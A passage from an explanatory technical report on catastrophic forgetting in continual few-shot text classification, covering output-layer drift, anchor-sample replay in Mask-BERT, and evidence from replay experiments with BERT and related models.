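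The old class vectors in the trained output layer moved far relative to the centres, while those in the probes hardly moved. This distance alone cannot show whether the vectors or the centres moved, since the centres shift whenever the encoder changes. But the distance was even larger with the encoder frozen, which keeps the centres fixed. This fits the output layer's update rule, since subtracting a novel text's features from an old class vector can turn the vector without shortening it much.

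Keeping the old class vectors fixed while the encoder went on training gave stronger evidence than the measurement. In the version of Pythia-410m that scores classes by cosine similarity, this raised final accuracy on CLINC150 from 6.0% to 64.3%.

Zhang, de La Chevasnerie and Fabre (2025) report a similar result in *Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension*, using a company's transcripts of spoken French. They extended a model that marked people, places and organisations to also mark phone numbers, email addresses and two kinds of account number. F1 for places fell from 63.1 to 42.2, but only to 60.3 when they froze the class vectors of the old types and kept training the encoder.

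Freezing the class vectors also made the encoder more stable. A measure of how much the features of places had changed shape fell from 1.01 to 0.22. This makes sense because the gradient that moves the features is built from the class vectors. Failures in the output layer and the encoder are therefore linked, and repairing one can protect the other. However, this result comes from one private dataset, and the new training data contained a few correctly labelled old entities, which would have helped.

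### Three measurements of the same models

Measured forgetting differs so much between probes and trained output layers that Kim and colleagues propose that researchers always report where they measured it. They computed backward transfer for the same models using the trained output layer, a probe, and a measure of how well the classes separate without a classifier.

For the last of these, they cluster the feature vectors without using the labels, match clusters to classes in the way that gives the best agreement, and measure the share of texts in the right cluster. A variant averages each class's feature vectors over half the test items, then assigns each remaining item to the class with the nearest average. Neither method trains new weights, so it can't learn to compensate for features that have become harder to separate.

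Through the trained output layer, forgetting looked severe, and through the probe it was close to zero for most models and methods. Separability generally fell in between. For Llama-3.2-1B, a generative model from Meta, plain sequential fine-tuning gave these values:

| Backward transfer (points) | Trained output layer | Clustering | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | −82.4 | −3.7 | −2.3 |
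| CLINC150 | −55.4 | −5.6 | −1.6 |
| FewRel | −68.4 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| TACRED | −72.1 | −14.6 | −6.0 |

So the encoder does get worse, but by a small fraction of what the output layer's results suggest. Clustering scores depend on choices such as the algorithm and the number of groups, and the researchers treat them as a rough proxy rather than as a measure of accuracy.

In one comparison, clustering a model's features even beat its trained output layer. The model was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned while replaying one old example per class. On FewRel, the output layer ended at 42.5% accuracy, while five clustering algorithms put between 60% and 64% of the texts in the right group. Clustering also did better on the other three streams of seven or more tasks, but the output layer did better on the topic datasets, which had only five tasks. Replaying so few examples evidently left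 the output layer much less accurate than the features allowed.

The growing list of classes explains only part of the disagreement. When encoder models such as BERT were given the task each text came from, backward transfer through the output layer was close to zero, but separability varied widely between models and methods. Providing the task can therefore hide changes in the encoder that would matter without it.

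### Retraining only the output layer

The most direct test is to retrain only the output layer and leave the rest of the damaged model unchanged. Kim and colleagues did this with three generative models of 0.4 to about 1 billion weights, which classify a text by writing the name of its class. After fine-tuning each model on all the tasks in sequence, they froze everything below the output layer. Before testing each task, they trained the output layer on that task's training data for up to three epochs. They restored the original output layer before moving to the next task.

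Retraining the output layer raised accuracy from 11.07% to 74.73%, averaged over the three models and five groups of datasets. Joint training reached 96.38%, so retraining recovered 64 of the 85 points lost during sequential fine-tuning, or about three quarters.

They also tested three methods that replay model-written texts and use distillation, which trains a model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. These methods started at about 41% and ended between 94.1% and 95.6%, recovering 96 to 99% of the gap. Their encoders were nearly as useful as those from joint training, even though their classifiers looked poor. This evidence is indirect for stored anchor samples because the replayed texts were generated.

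The 74.73% result is only diagnostic, because the procedure behind it could not be deployed. The procedure needs the full labelled training data of every old task, and anyone who has that could use joint training. It also needs to know which task it will be tested on next. The publisher would have to tune the output layer on thousands of World and Sports items, test it on those two classes, and then switch to another output layer for Business and Science. No version of the classifier would have to tell a Business item from a Sports item. A deployable version retrains once from a small buffer and recovers less accuracy.

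This hint makes the recovered share too optimistic for class-incremental learning because it hides any mixing between tasks. The all-class probe of Zheng and colleagues does not have this weakness, so it is better evidence that old and new classes remain separable.

The average also combines very different results from the individual datasets. After retraining, plain sequential fine-tuning still scored about 44 points below joint training on FewRel with each of the three models, while the gap on TACRED was between −0.3 and 1.2 points. Kim and colleagues interpret a large remaining gap as a loss in the encoder, which should be treated with replay or another method that acts on the encoder.

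That reading is doubtful for FewRel. Their separability scores for Llama-3.2-1B show almost no loss on FewRel and the largest loss on TACRED, although these scores come from separate training runs. The probe results also conflict with it. For Pythia-410m on FewRel, retraining the output layer gave 51.3%, whereas the probe of Zheng and colleagues reached 77.4%, even though it had to choose among all 80 relations. The two groups trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the encoder accounts for closer to 18 points of the gap than 44.

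Part of the difference may come from the retraining method. Retraining adjusted the output layer to produce only the first token of the class name, but the test required the whole name to match, so a model with good features could still fail.

### What replay has to repair

These results suggest that replay could help in two ways. The first is by realigning the output layer. Training on Business items lowers the Sports score, and replaying stored match reports offsets this. Realignment changes few weights and can be done after the second round of training, with the encoder frozen. It seems to matter more than the second way for classes that pretraining already separates well, such as the intents in CLINC150.

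Stored examples can also protect the encoder, but only if they are replayed while the encoder is training. Retraining the output layer afterwards cannot recover a distinction that the features no longer contain. This protection matters more in very small models and where fine-tuning has taught the encoder a lot, as on FewRel and Yahoo.

Ordinary replay uses each stored example to update both the class vectors and the encoder. Tao and colleagues examined how much each changed in a BERT model trained on AG News and then on Amazon reviews, with three rounds of replay. During replay, the class vectors turned by a negligible amount, less than 0.001. The features of the old news items turned back towards their class vectors, while those of the reviews moved slightly away from theirs.

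This can be reconciled with the finding that forgetting comes from moving class vectors. A score depends only on how vectors and features lie relative to each other, so moving the features can make up for a displaced vector. The learning rate may determine whether the vectors or the features move. Zheng and colleagues trained the output layer at a hundred times the encoder's learning rate, which would make the class vectors move much more. Tao and colleagues also took measurements only during the brief periods of replay, not during the long stretches of new data between them.

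If the publisher keeps its World and Sports items until after the second round, it can find out which repair it needs by training one probe on them before that round and another after it. If probe accuracy holds steady while the classifier's accuracy on the same items drops sharply, realigning the output layer should recover most of the loss. If probe accuracy also drops, the encoder needs protection during training. The test is much less informative about telling Business from Sports, because a probe that learns Business from five items can fail even when the features are good.

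## How does anchor-sample replay work, step by step?

*Mask-guided BERT for Few Shot Text Classification* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of anchor replay called Mask-BERT. It adapts an image classifier from *Mask-guided Vision Transformer (MG-ViT) for Few-Shot Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). Both methods train on base classes first and then on a mixture of old and new examples.

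Other researchers use "anchor" differently. *Liberating Seen Classes* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses it for texts that a language model writes to represent the novel classes, with no base-class data. In other work, an anchor is a point in feature space that guides the generation of synthetic examples.

### The procedure

Mask-BERT has six steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on all the labelled examples of the base classes.
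2. Run every base example and every novel example through the fine-tuned encoder and record its features.
3. Find the centre of each base class in feature space.
4. Score each base example by its distance to its own class centre minus its distance to the novel examples.
5. In each base class, keep the K examples with the lowest scores, where K is the number of labelled examples per novel class. These are the anchors.
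6. Fine-tune the model on the anchors and the novel examples together, with an output layer that has a row for every base and novel class.

The scores in step 4 depend on the novel examples, so the publisher can't choose its anchors until it has some Business and Science items. Until then it must keep all its World and Sports items. A publisher that has to delete them after the first round would need a selection rule that uses only the old data.

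### Choosing the anchors

The score of a base example $x$ is

$$s(x) = d_b(x) - d_n(x)$$

where $d_b$ is the distance to its class centre and $d_n$ is the distance to the novel examples. Both are Euclidean, meaning straight-line distances between feature vectors. Liao and colleagues want anchors near the centre because this should exclude noisy examples. They want them far from the novel examples so that the anchors do not make the novel classes harder to learn.

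Here are invented distances for three Sports items, with the Sports centre at a distance of 8 from the nearest novel item:

| Sports item | Distance to Sports centre | Distance to nearest novel item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Report on transfer fees | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Chess column | 5 | 12.5 | −7.5 |

If K were 2, the rule would keep the chess column and the match report and drop the report on transfer fees, which resembles a Business item. But the chess column is as atypical of Sports as the transfer-fee report. It scores better than the match report because it lies on the opposite side of the centre from the novel items.

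An item 5 units from the centre can be at most 5 units farther from a novel item than the centre is, so no item can score lower than the centre, which scores −8 here. An outlier directly behind the centre gets the same score as the centre. Outliers in other directions score worse, so the rule excludes many noisy examples but not all.

Liao and colleagues compute the distance from every base example to every novel example, but do not specify how they combine these distances into one number. The table uses the distance to the nearest novel example. If the report on transfer fees is 4 from the nearest Business example but 9 on average from all ten novel examples, its score is 1 with the nearest distance and −4 with the average. Using the average would therefore make base examples that resemble only one of the new classes more likely to be selected. The journal version, *Mask-guided BERT for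 few-shot text classification* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), links to the code, which should show how the distances are combined.

### The training set for the second round

Liao and colleagues divide DBpedia's 14 categories into 8 base and 6 novel classes. With K = 5, the second round has 8 × 5 = 40 anchors and 6 × 5 = 30 novel examples, for a total of 70 texts. The publisher's problem has two base and two novel classes, so the same K gives ten anchors and ten novel examples.

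This gives every class the same number of examples, unlike joint training on all the old data. But five items have to represent everything the model learned about Sports from thousands.

The main loss is cross-entropy, summed over the set of anchors $A$ and the set of novel examples $N$:

$$L_{cross} = \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,A\,\cup\,N} -\ln P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the softmax probability of the correct class $y$ for text $x$. The softmax covers the classes from both rounds, 14 in total for DBpedia. Training therefore compares each anchor's correct class with the novel classes, and each novel example's correct class with the base classes. Sequential fine-tuning on novel examples makes only the second comparison.

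The two rounds use different settings:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | all base examples | K anchors per base class and K examples per novel class (K = 5 or 8) |
| Epochs | 8 | 50 for DBpedia, 150 for AG News |
| Training method | AdamW | SignSGD |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |

AdamW is a variant of Adam. SignSGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves up or down by the learning rate. If the 20 texts of a 5-shot AG News problem fit in one batch, 150 epochs are 150 updates, and no weight can move more than 150 × 0.00004 = 0.006. This limits the damage from so many passes, although thousands of small changes can still add up to a large change in a score.

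### How an anchor pushes back

The example with two features shows what replay adds. The model starts with a margin of 3 on the base text, $h_b = (1, 0.5)$, and −1 on the novel text, $h_n = (1, -0.5)$. Now suppose that the base text is an anchor and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the novel class on it. With a learning rate of 1, one step on the anchor changes its margin by

$$2q\,(h_b \cdot h_b) = 2.5\,q$$

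At a margin of 3, $q$ is 0.047 and the step adds only 0.12, whereas at a margin of 0, $q$ is 0.5 and the step adds 1.25. The anchor therefore has roughly ten times as much effect when the model is about to lose the old class as it does at the start.

The first step on the novel text lowers the base margin by 1.10, and the step on the anchor restores 0.12 of that. As the base margin shrinks, the steps on the anchor get larger, while the steps on the novel text get smaller because the model now classifies it correctly. The next table compares training on the novel text alone with training on both texts, where each update is the sum of one step on each.

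| Updates | Base margin, no anchor | Base margin, with anchor | Novel margin, no anchor | Novel margin, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 22 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With the anchor, the base margin drops to 1.8 after two updates and then rises above its starting value. The novel margin ends at 3.2 instead of 4.0, but this doesn't change the prediction.

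An anchor can also repair damage that has already happened. After 22 updates on the novel text alone, a single update on the novel text and the anchor together raises the base margin from about 0 to 1.2 and lowers the novel margin from 4.0 to 3.3. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues saw a similarly rapid recovery in BERT after four updates on old examples.

Replay protects other base texts less than it protects the anchor. A second base text with features (1, −0.1), which is closer to the novel text than to the anchor, starts with a margin of 1.8. After 22 updates, its margin is −2.4 without the anchor and −0.6 with it. Replay reduces the damage, but the model still misclassifies this text, even though the anchor's margin is larger than it was at the start.

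This is a concern for Mask-BERT, which selects old items far from the novel examples. Such items usually have large margins, so replaying them does little to correct the model until it has changed a good deal. By then it may already misclassify old items nearer to the new classes.

SignSGD adds up the gradients of all the texts in a batch and then takes the sign. The size of each step is fixed, so the anchor can affect only its direction. In the example, the novel text and the anchor pull the weight difference on the shared first feature in opposite directions. The weight difference moves in the novel text's direction as long as the model is more wrong about the novel text than about the anchor, and then it reverses.

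### A dip before the recovery

Real networks show the same fall and recovery, often in a much more extreme form. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested image classifiers after every update instead of only at the end of each task. They found that even with replay, accuracy on old classes dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

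They explain it by splitting the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla L = \alpha\,\nabla L_{plasticity} + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{stability}$$

The plasticity part comes from the new examples and the stability part from the replayed ones, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. When the new task begins, the network already fits the old examples well, so the stability part is close to zero and the new examples dominate. The stability part grows only as the network gets worse at the old examples. De Lange and colleagues conclude that replay works at least partly by making the network relearn what it has just forgotten.

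Accuracy on earlier tasks can drop almost to zero during training. In one experiment with 100 image classes split into 20 tasks, the network ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy each earlier task reached along the way averaged 0.5%. The gap was larger when the tasks were less similar. Rotating handwritten digits by 80 degrees between tasks instead of 10 reduced final accuracy by 6.6 points and the average low point from 94.3% to 69.2%.

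Storing more anchors would not remove the dip. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop even when the network replayed all the old data. The output layer seems to be the main cause, as it is for forgetting without replay. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with 2,000 stored examples, then used the same features to assign each image to the nearest class average instead of using the output layer. On 100 image classes in five tasks, this reduced the largest drop from 54% of the starting accuracy to 24%, and to 14% when they computed the averages from all the old data.

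*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually changes the weight of current-task examples when they enter the buffer. This makes the drop substantially smaller than an abrupt change does.

Most of this evidence comes from image networks, many of which started from random weights, so the drop in BERT could be much larger or smaller. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) applies the same explanation to language models, whose ability to follow instructions first declines and then recovers during further pretraining.

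The dip makes it risky for the publisher to stop training as soon as the model classifies the ten new items correctly. In the two-feature example, the model classifies the novel text correctly after one update, but the base margin reaches its lowest point after two. Testing on held-out World and Sports items throughout the second round would show whether the old classes are still recovering.

### Masking the anchors

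Liao and colleagues replay only part of each anchor. They estimate how much each token contributes to the model's prediction, keep the stretch that contributes most, and mask the rest. At a mask ratio of 0.25, they would keep ten consecutive tokens of a 40-token match report. They tried ratios from 0.05 to 0.85, and the choice made little difference.

Examples of the new classes are not masked. There are so few of them that the model has little basis for identifying which tokens matter, and masking would waste scarce data.

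To estimate the contributions, Mask-BERT uses a method called Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method compares the input $x$ with an empty baseline $x'$, which for text can be a vector of zeros in place of each token's embedding (the numbers that represent the token inside the model). It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and accumulates the gradient of the model's output $F$ along the way:

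$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program adds up the gradients at a limited number of points. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the exact value.

In the two-feature example, each feature of the base text can stand for a token. At the baseline (0, 0), the margin is 0, so the model gives the base class a probability of 0.5. At the base text, the margin is 3 and the probability is 0.95. The first feature adds 2 to the margin and the second adds 1, so Integrated Gradients assigns them 0.30 and 0.15, which add up to the full 0.45 rise in probability.

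The gradient at the text alone would give only 0.09 and 0.05. The model is already confident there, so small changes to the input barely affect its output.

Liao and colleagues intend the mask to select fragments related to the novel data, but their mask generator takes only the anchor, the current model and the mask ratio as input. The novel texts can influence it only through the model's weights, so the mask is better understood as keeping the parts of the anchor that the current model uses to classify it.

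They recompute the masks in every epoch and argue that this variation makes the model more robust, because the meaning of the anchor stays the same. Masking could help preserve the old classes by stopping the model from memorising five complete match reports, but it could also hurt, because it trains the model on fragments and readers' items will be complete.

### The contrastive loss

The other addition acts directly on the features. For each text in a batch, the contrastive loss compares its similarity to texts of the same class with its similarity to texts of other classes:

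$$L_{ctra} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{D}{S}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of $e^{\cos(z,\,z')}$ over the other texts of the same class, where $z$ and $z'$ are the feature vectors of the two texts. $D$ is the same sum over the texts of other classes. The loss falls when texts of the same class move together or texts of different classes move apart. Mask-BERT adds it to the cross-entropy loss with equal weight:

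$$L_{total} = L_{cross} + L_{ctra}$$

Suppose a match report has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to another match report, and of 0.8 and 0.7 to two Business items. The contrastive loss is then 1.00. If training lowers the similarities to the Business items to 0 and −0.1, the loss falls to 0.57.

A batch with all 20 texts of a 5-shot AG News problem contains 190 pairs, of which 150 consist of texts from different classes. In 100 of these, one text belongs to an old class and the other to a new one. The contrastive loss therefore trains the encoder directly to keep old and new topics apart. Cross-entropy also trains it to do this, but through the class vectors.

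### What the anchors were meant to do

Liao and colleagues introduced anchors to reduce overfitting, not to prevent forgetting. Five examples per class are too few for BERT to learn stable features. Anchors come from a large dataset that the model has already learned well, so their features are more stable and can guide the model as it learns the new classes. The selection rule is also meant to help with the new classes, since it avoids old items that would make those classes harder to separate.

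Their tests match this aim, since they report accuracy only on test items from the novel classes, and adding anchors improved it. These results don't show whether anchors also preserve the base classes. The gradients give a good reason to expect some protection, at least for old texts that resemble the anchors, but only a test on held-out base-class items can measure how much.

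## Has anchor replay been shown to preserve the base classes?

So far, researchers have shown this only indirectly. Mask-BERT's published tests leave out the base classes, so the best evidence with so few examples comes from *Continual Few-shot Relation Learning via Embedding Space Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Qin and Joty, 2022). In their experiments, a BERT model that replayed one stored example per class did far better than one that replayed none. But they combined old and new classes in a single score, so the accuracy on the base classes is uncertain.

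### What Mask-BERT's tests measured

Liao and colleagues used six datasets: AG News, DBpedia, web search snippets, transcripts of people describing medical symptoms, and two collections of sentences from medical abstracts (PubMed20k and NICTA-PIBOSO). They gave the model 5 or 8 examples of each novel class and repeated every experiment with ten random draws of those examples. The plain BERT baseline also trained on the base classes first, but had no anchors in the second round. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on test items from the novel classes.

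| Dataset | Base / novel classes | BERT, 5-shot | Mask-BERT, 5-shot | BERT, 8-shot | Mask-BERT, 8-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2 / 2 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 83.5 |
| DBpedia | 8 / 6 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Snippets | 4 / 4 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Symptoms | 4 / 3 | 78.2 | 88.8 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| PubMed20k | 3 / 2 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| NICTA-PIBOSO | 3 / 2 | 69.6 | 75.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 |

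Mask-BERT did better in all twelve comparisons, which is good evidence that the method as a whole helps with novel classes. But such results are also possible without anchors. NSP-BERT instead turns classification into BERT's pretraining task of judging whether one sentence follows another. It reached 82.0% on AG News with five examples, but did much worse than Mask-BERT on PubMed20k, at 70.1%.

These scores would not reveal forgetting. After the second round, the publisher's model could label every World and Sports item as Business and still score 100% on a test with only Business and Science items.

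Liao and colleagues also plotted the features of DBpedia texts in two dimensions during the second round, apparently with the base classes included. The classes separated in both plain BERT and Mask-BERT. However, the texts came from the training set, and separation in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence of accuracy on new base-class items. The abstract of the journal version, published in December 2024, does not mention forgetting or base-class accuracy.

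### How much the anchors contributed

Liao and colleagues added the parts of Mask-BERT to plain BERT in steps, using five examples per novel class on two datasets. The figures are again novel-class accuracy (%), with the standard deviation over the ten draws.

| Second round of training | AG News | NICTA-PIBOSO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 75.3 ± 9.5 | 69.6 ± 5.4 |
| With contrastive loss | 76.4 ± 7.2 | 70.7 ± 5.0 |
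| With chosen anchors | 79.8 ± 5.8 | 73.0 ± 4.4 |
| With contrastive loss and random anchors | 80.7 ± 4.0 | 73.2 ± 4.6 |
| With contrastive loss and chosen anchors | 80.9 ± 5.2 | 74.0 ± 4.4 |
| The same, with random masks | 81.1 ± 3.5 | 72.9 ± 3.8 |
| The same, with Mask-BERT's own masks | 82.1 ± 4.0 | 75.5 ± 4.3 |

Anchors chosen by the selection rule, used alone, raised accuracy by 4.5 points on AG News and 3.4 on NICTA-PIBOSO. Most of this benefit seems to come from having any anchors at all. With the contrastive loss in place, random anchors added 4.3 points on AG News and 2.5 on NICTA-PIBOSO. Chosen anchors added 4.5 and 3.3, so the selection rule contributed 0.2 and 0.8 points.

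The spreads show how little can be concluded from differences of this size. A standard deviation describes how much the result varies from one draw to the next. The average of ten draws is more stable, and the standard error of the difference between two such averages is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{10}}$$

For chosen and random anchors on AG News, the standard error of the difference is √((5.2² + 4.0²) / 10) = 2.1 points, about ten times the observed difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points worse than random to 4.5 points better on AG News, and from about 3.5 points worse to 5 points better on NICTA-PIBOSO. The selection rule could therefore help by several points, make no difference or do mild harm. If all the versions trained on the same ten draws, comparing them draw by draw would be more precise, but Liao and colleagues report only the averages and spreads.

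Adding chosen anchors to plain BERT improved results by only 1.3 standard errors on AG News and 1.5 on NICTA-PIBOSO. This gain is still more credible than the effect of selection because it is larger and because anchors also helped on both datasets when the contrastive loss was used.

Masking added 1.2 and 1.5 points over unmasked anchors, but Liao and colleagues chose the best of nine mask ratios and do not say which data they used to choose it. If they used test accuracy, part of the gain would come from picking the ratio that happened to score best on the test set.

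### One stored example per class

Qin and Joty divided the 80 relations in FewRel into eight tasks of ten. The first task had 100 training sentences per relation and each later task had five, so the first ten relations correspond to base classes. After each task, they kept one sentence per relation. They repeated the experiment six times with different task orders and measured accuracy on all the relations learned so far, old and new together.

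One of their comparison methods, EMR, is close to plain anchor replay, since it trains on the stored sentences together with the new ones. With BERT as the encoder, the average accuracies were:

| Accuracy on all relations so far (%) | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 4 | After task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences only | 96.4 | 70.2 | 54.2 | 34.0 |
| Replay of one sentence per relation (EMR) | 96.4 | 88.0 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
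| Joint training | 96.4 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 69.7 |

The second task most closely matches the publisher's problem because it has one set of well-learned classes and one set of 5-shot classes. On that task, replaying ten sentences worked as well as joint training on all 1,000 base sentences. After the eighth task, replay was 6 points below joint training but had closed 83% of the gap.

The combined score also limits how much the replay model can have forgotten. If every relation has the same number of test sentences, the base and novel relations each make up half the score after task 2. With an overall score of 88.0%, accuracy on the base relations would be 76.0% if the model got every novel sentence right, and higher if it got any wrong. Base accuracy therefore fell by at most about 20 points from 96.4%, and probably by much less, since a model is unlikely to reach 100% on relations it learned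 from five sentences each.

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to replay. Without replay, the overall score was 70.2%, so base accuracy could have been anywhere from 40% to 100%. In principle, replay could have improved accuracy on the novel relations alone, as anchors did in Mask-BERT's tests.

The results after task 8 make that unlikely. Replay was then ahead by 29.7 points. The ten newest relations made up an eighth of the test, so they can account for at most 12.5 of those points. The other 17.2 or more must come from the 70 older relations, on which replay therefore raised accuracy by an average of at least about 20 points. Some of this gain could reflect better learning when the relations were new, and only ten of the 70 were base classes. Still, it is strong evidence that replaying one example per class helps a model recognise classes from earlier rounds.

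However, Qin and Joty trained only BERT's top layer and an extra linear layer. Because most of the encoder stayed fixed, their results are weak evidence about whether so few anchors could protect an encoder that is trained in full, as in Mask-BERT.

They also tested their own method, ERDA, without the stored examples, using an older type of network (a Bi-LSTM) instead of BERT. ERDA also adds further losses and extra training sentences from Wikipedia. After task 2, accuracy was 79.2% with the stored examples and 77.6% without them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. After task 8, it was 53.2% with them and 40.3% without. Stored examples may matter little after one added round but a great deal after seven, at least when other parts of the method already limit forgetting.

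In the same experiments, joint training reached 50.0% after task 8, less than ERDA. Qin and Joty attribute this to the extreme imbalance between the first task and the later ones.

Later work on the same problem still reports the combined score. Ma, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Continual Few-Shot Relation Extractors*, also store one example per relation, but they use ChatGPT to write more examples based on it. They replay the stored and generated examples after training on the new task instead of mixing them with the new data. Their accuracy on TACRED was 6.28% higher than the previous best method's, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of replay. *Few-Shot, No Problem* (2025) adds written descriptions of the relations to the stored examples and also reports accuracy after each task.

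### What separate scores reveal

Xia and colleagues scored base and novel classes separately in their Banking77 benchmark, with the model choosing among all classes. The benchmark adds new intents in five rounds. Its rules forbid retraining on old examples, so it does not test anchors, but it shows why the separate scores matter. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on all 70 intents, calculated from the separate scores and the number of test items.

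| Method | Base intents, before round 1 (%) | Base intents, after round 5 (%) | 50 new intents, after round 5 (%) | All intents, after round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTAILMENT | 96.4 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| HYBRID | 96.1 | 95.6 | 65.3 | 74.0 |
| DyFewShot | 81.0 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 23.5 |

ENTAILMENT predicts whether a customer's message implies the name of an intent, such as "get physical card". HYBRID also learns to predict whether two messages have the same intent. ENTAILMENT has the higher combined score, but it lost 7 points on the base intents, while HYBRID lost less than one. DyFewShot, adapted from image classification, kept its accuracy on the base intents but learned almost none of the new ones.

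HYBRID retained 95.6% on the base classes without replay, so high base accuracy after anchor replay is weak evidence that the anchors helped unless the same model forgets without them. The amount of forgetting also depends heavily on other training choices, such as the learning rate. Xia and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate in Mask-BERT's first round.

Pasunuru, Stoyanov and Bansal (2021), in *Continual Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification*, also report old and new performance separately, but they add new kinds of text under the existing labels instead of new classes. They trained RoBERTa-large, a larger model based on BERT, on a full dataset and collected the kinds of text it often misclassified. They then fine-tuned it on these kinds one at a time, with five examples per label for each.

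On film reviews labelled positive or negative, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on the original test set at 96.0% and raised accuracy on the difficult reviews from 11.1% to 32.4%. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original test set from 92.5% to 90.6% and raised accuracy on the difficult pairs from 0.7% to 20.5%.

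The gradient account predicts forgetting this mild, since every round contained examples of every label. The publisher should not expect the same stability. The results show the trade-off again. On SNLI, assigning each text to the nearest class average raised accuracy on the difficult pairs to 43.6% but lowered it to 70.9% on the original test set. A method that restrains changes to important weights kept accuracy on the original test set at 92.5% but reached only 5.4% on the difficult pairs.

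### The missing experiment

A direct test of anchor replay would train copies of one base model on four different sets of data:

| Data for the second round | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Novel examples only | How much the model forgets without replay |
| Novel examples and random anchors | The effect of replay |
| Novel examples and chosen anchors | The effect of the selection rule |
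| Novel examples and all base examples | What is lost by keeping only a few |

Each copy would choose among all the classes. Researchers would report its accuracy on held-out base items, on novel items and on both together, and would also need its base accuracy from before the second round. They should leave out the masks and the contrastive loss at first, so that the copies differ only in their anchors, and train every copy for the same number of updates. A model that learns less usually forgets less, so it would also help to compare base accuracy at points where the copies have reached the same novel accuracy.

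The comparison should include two versions of joint training, one with the data in its natural proportions and one that samples every class equally often. Otherwise, joint training's weakness on novel classes could make replay look better than it is.

Mask-BERT always uses equal numbers of anchors and novel examples, so its 8-shot results combine the effects of having more of each. Experiments should vary the two numbers separately, for example with 1, 5, 8 and 20 of each.

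Ten draws would be too few to judge the selection rule. If the standard deviations were about 4.5 points, as in the Mask-BERT experiments, researchers would need roughly 80 draws per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Fewer would be enough if they used the same draws in every condition and compared the results pair by pair.

The choice of classes matters too. The four AG News topics can be split into two base and two novel classes in six ways, and the base and novel topics are more alike in some splits than in others. Base items that resemble a novel class also need a separate score, because Mask-BERT's rule tends to leave them out of the anchors. For the publisher, these would include Sports items about transfer fees, which the model could start to label as Business while still labelling every match report correctly.

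## How much accuracy do stored examples restore, and how many are needed?

In experiments with BERT, replay from a large buffer has brought accuracy to within a few points of joint training. With only one stored example per class, replay has typically recovered about 40% of the lost accuracy. Such results are hard to compare because researchers describe the amount of replay in several ways.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

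- **Buffer size** is the number of old examples in storage.
- **Replay rate** is the number of replayed examples for each new one.
- **Batch share** is the fraction of a training batch that consists of replayed examples.

In *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning*, Holla, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2020) also separate the replay rate $r$ from the interval $R_I$ between replays. After every $R_I$ new examples, the model trains on $r \times R_I$ examples from the buffer. They warn that a high replay rate adds a lot of computation and brings the method close to joint training.

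The five-dataset BERT experiment of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues and Mask-BERT's 5-shot AG News problem are near opposites:

| | BERT on five datasets | Mask-BERT on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | 575,000 | 10 |
| Buffer size at the end | 575,000 | 10 |
| Examples replayed, counting repeats | 5,700 | 1,500 |
| Replay rate | 1% | 100% |
| Batch share | 100% in a few batches, 0% in the rest | 50%, if all 20 texts share a batch |

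BERT trained on a small random part of a very large buffer, mostly once per example, while Mask-BERT trained on the same ten anchors 150 times. The publisher can't copy the 1% replay rate, because with ten new items it would replay only a tenth of an old one.

Percentages of stored data are also misleading, because the same percentage can mean very different numbers of examples per class. One percent of the five datasets is 5,750 texts, or about 174 per class, while one percent of CLINC150's training data is one request per intent.

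### Sparse replay

In their main experiment, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues stored every example and replayed 100 random ones after every 10,000 new ones. Average final accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 18.4% without replay and 73.6% for joint training. Replay therefore recovered 71% of the gap. Final accuracy (%) on each dataset, in the order of training, was:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Average |
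|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
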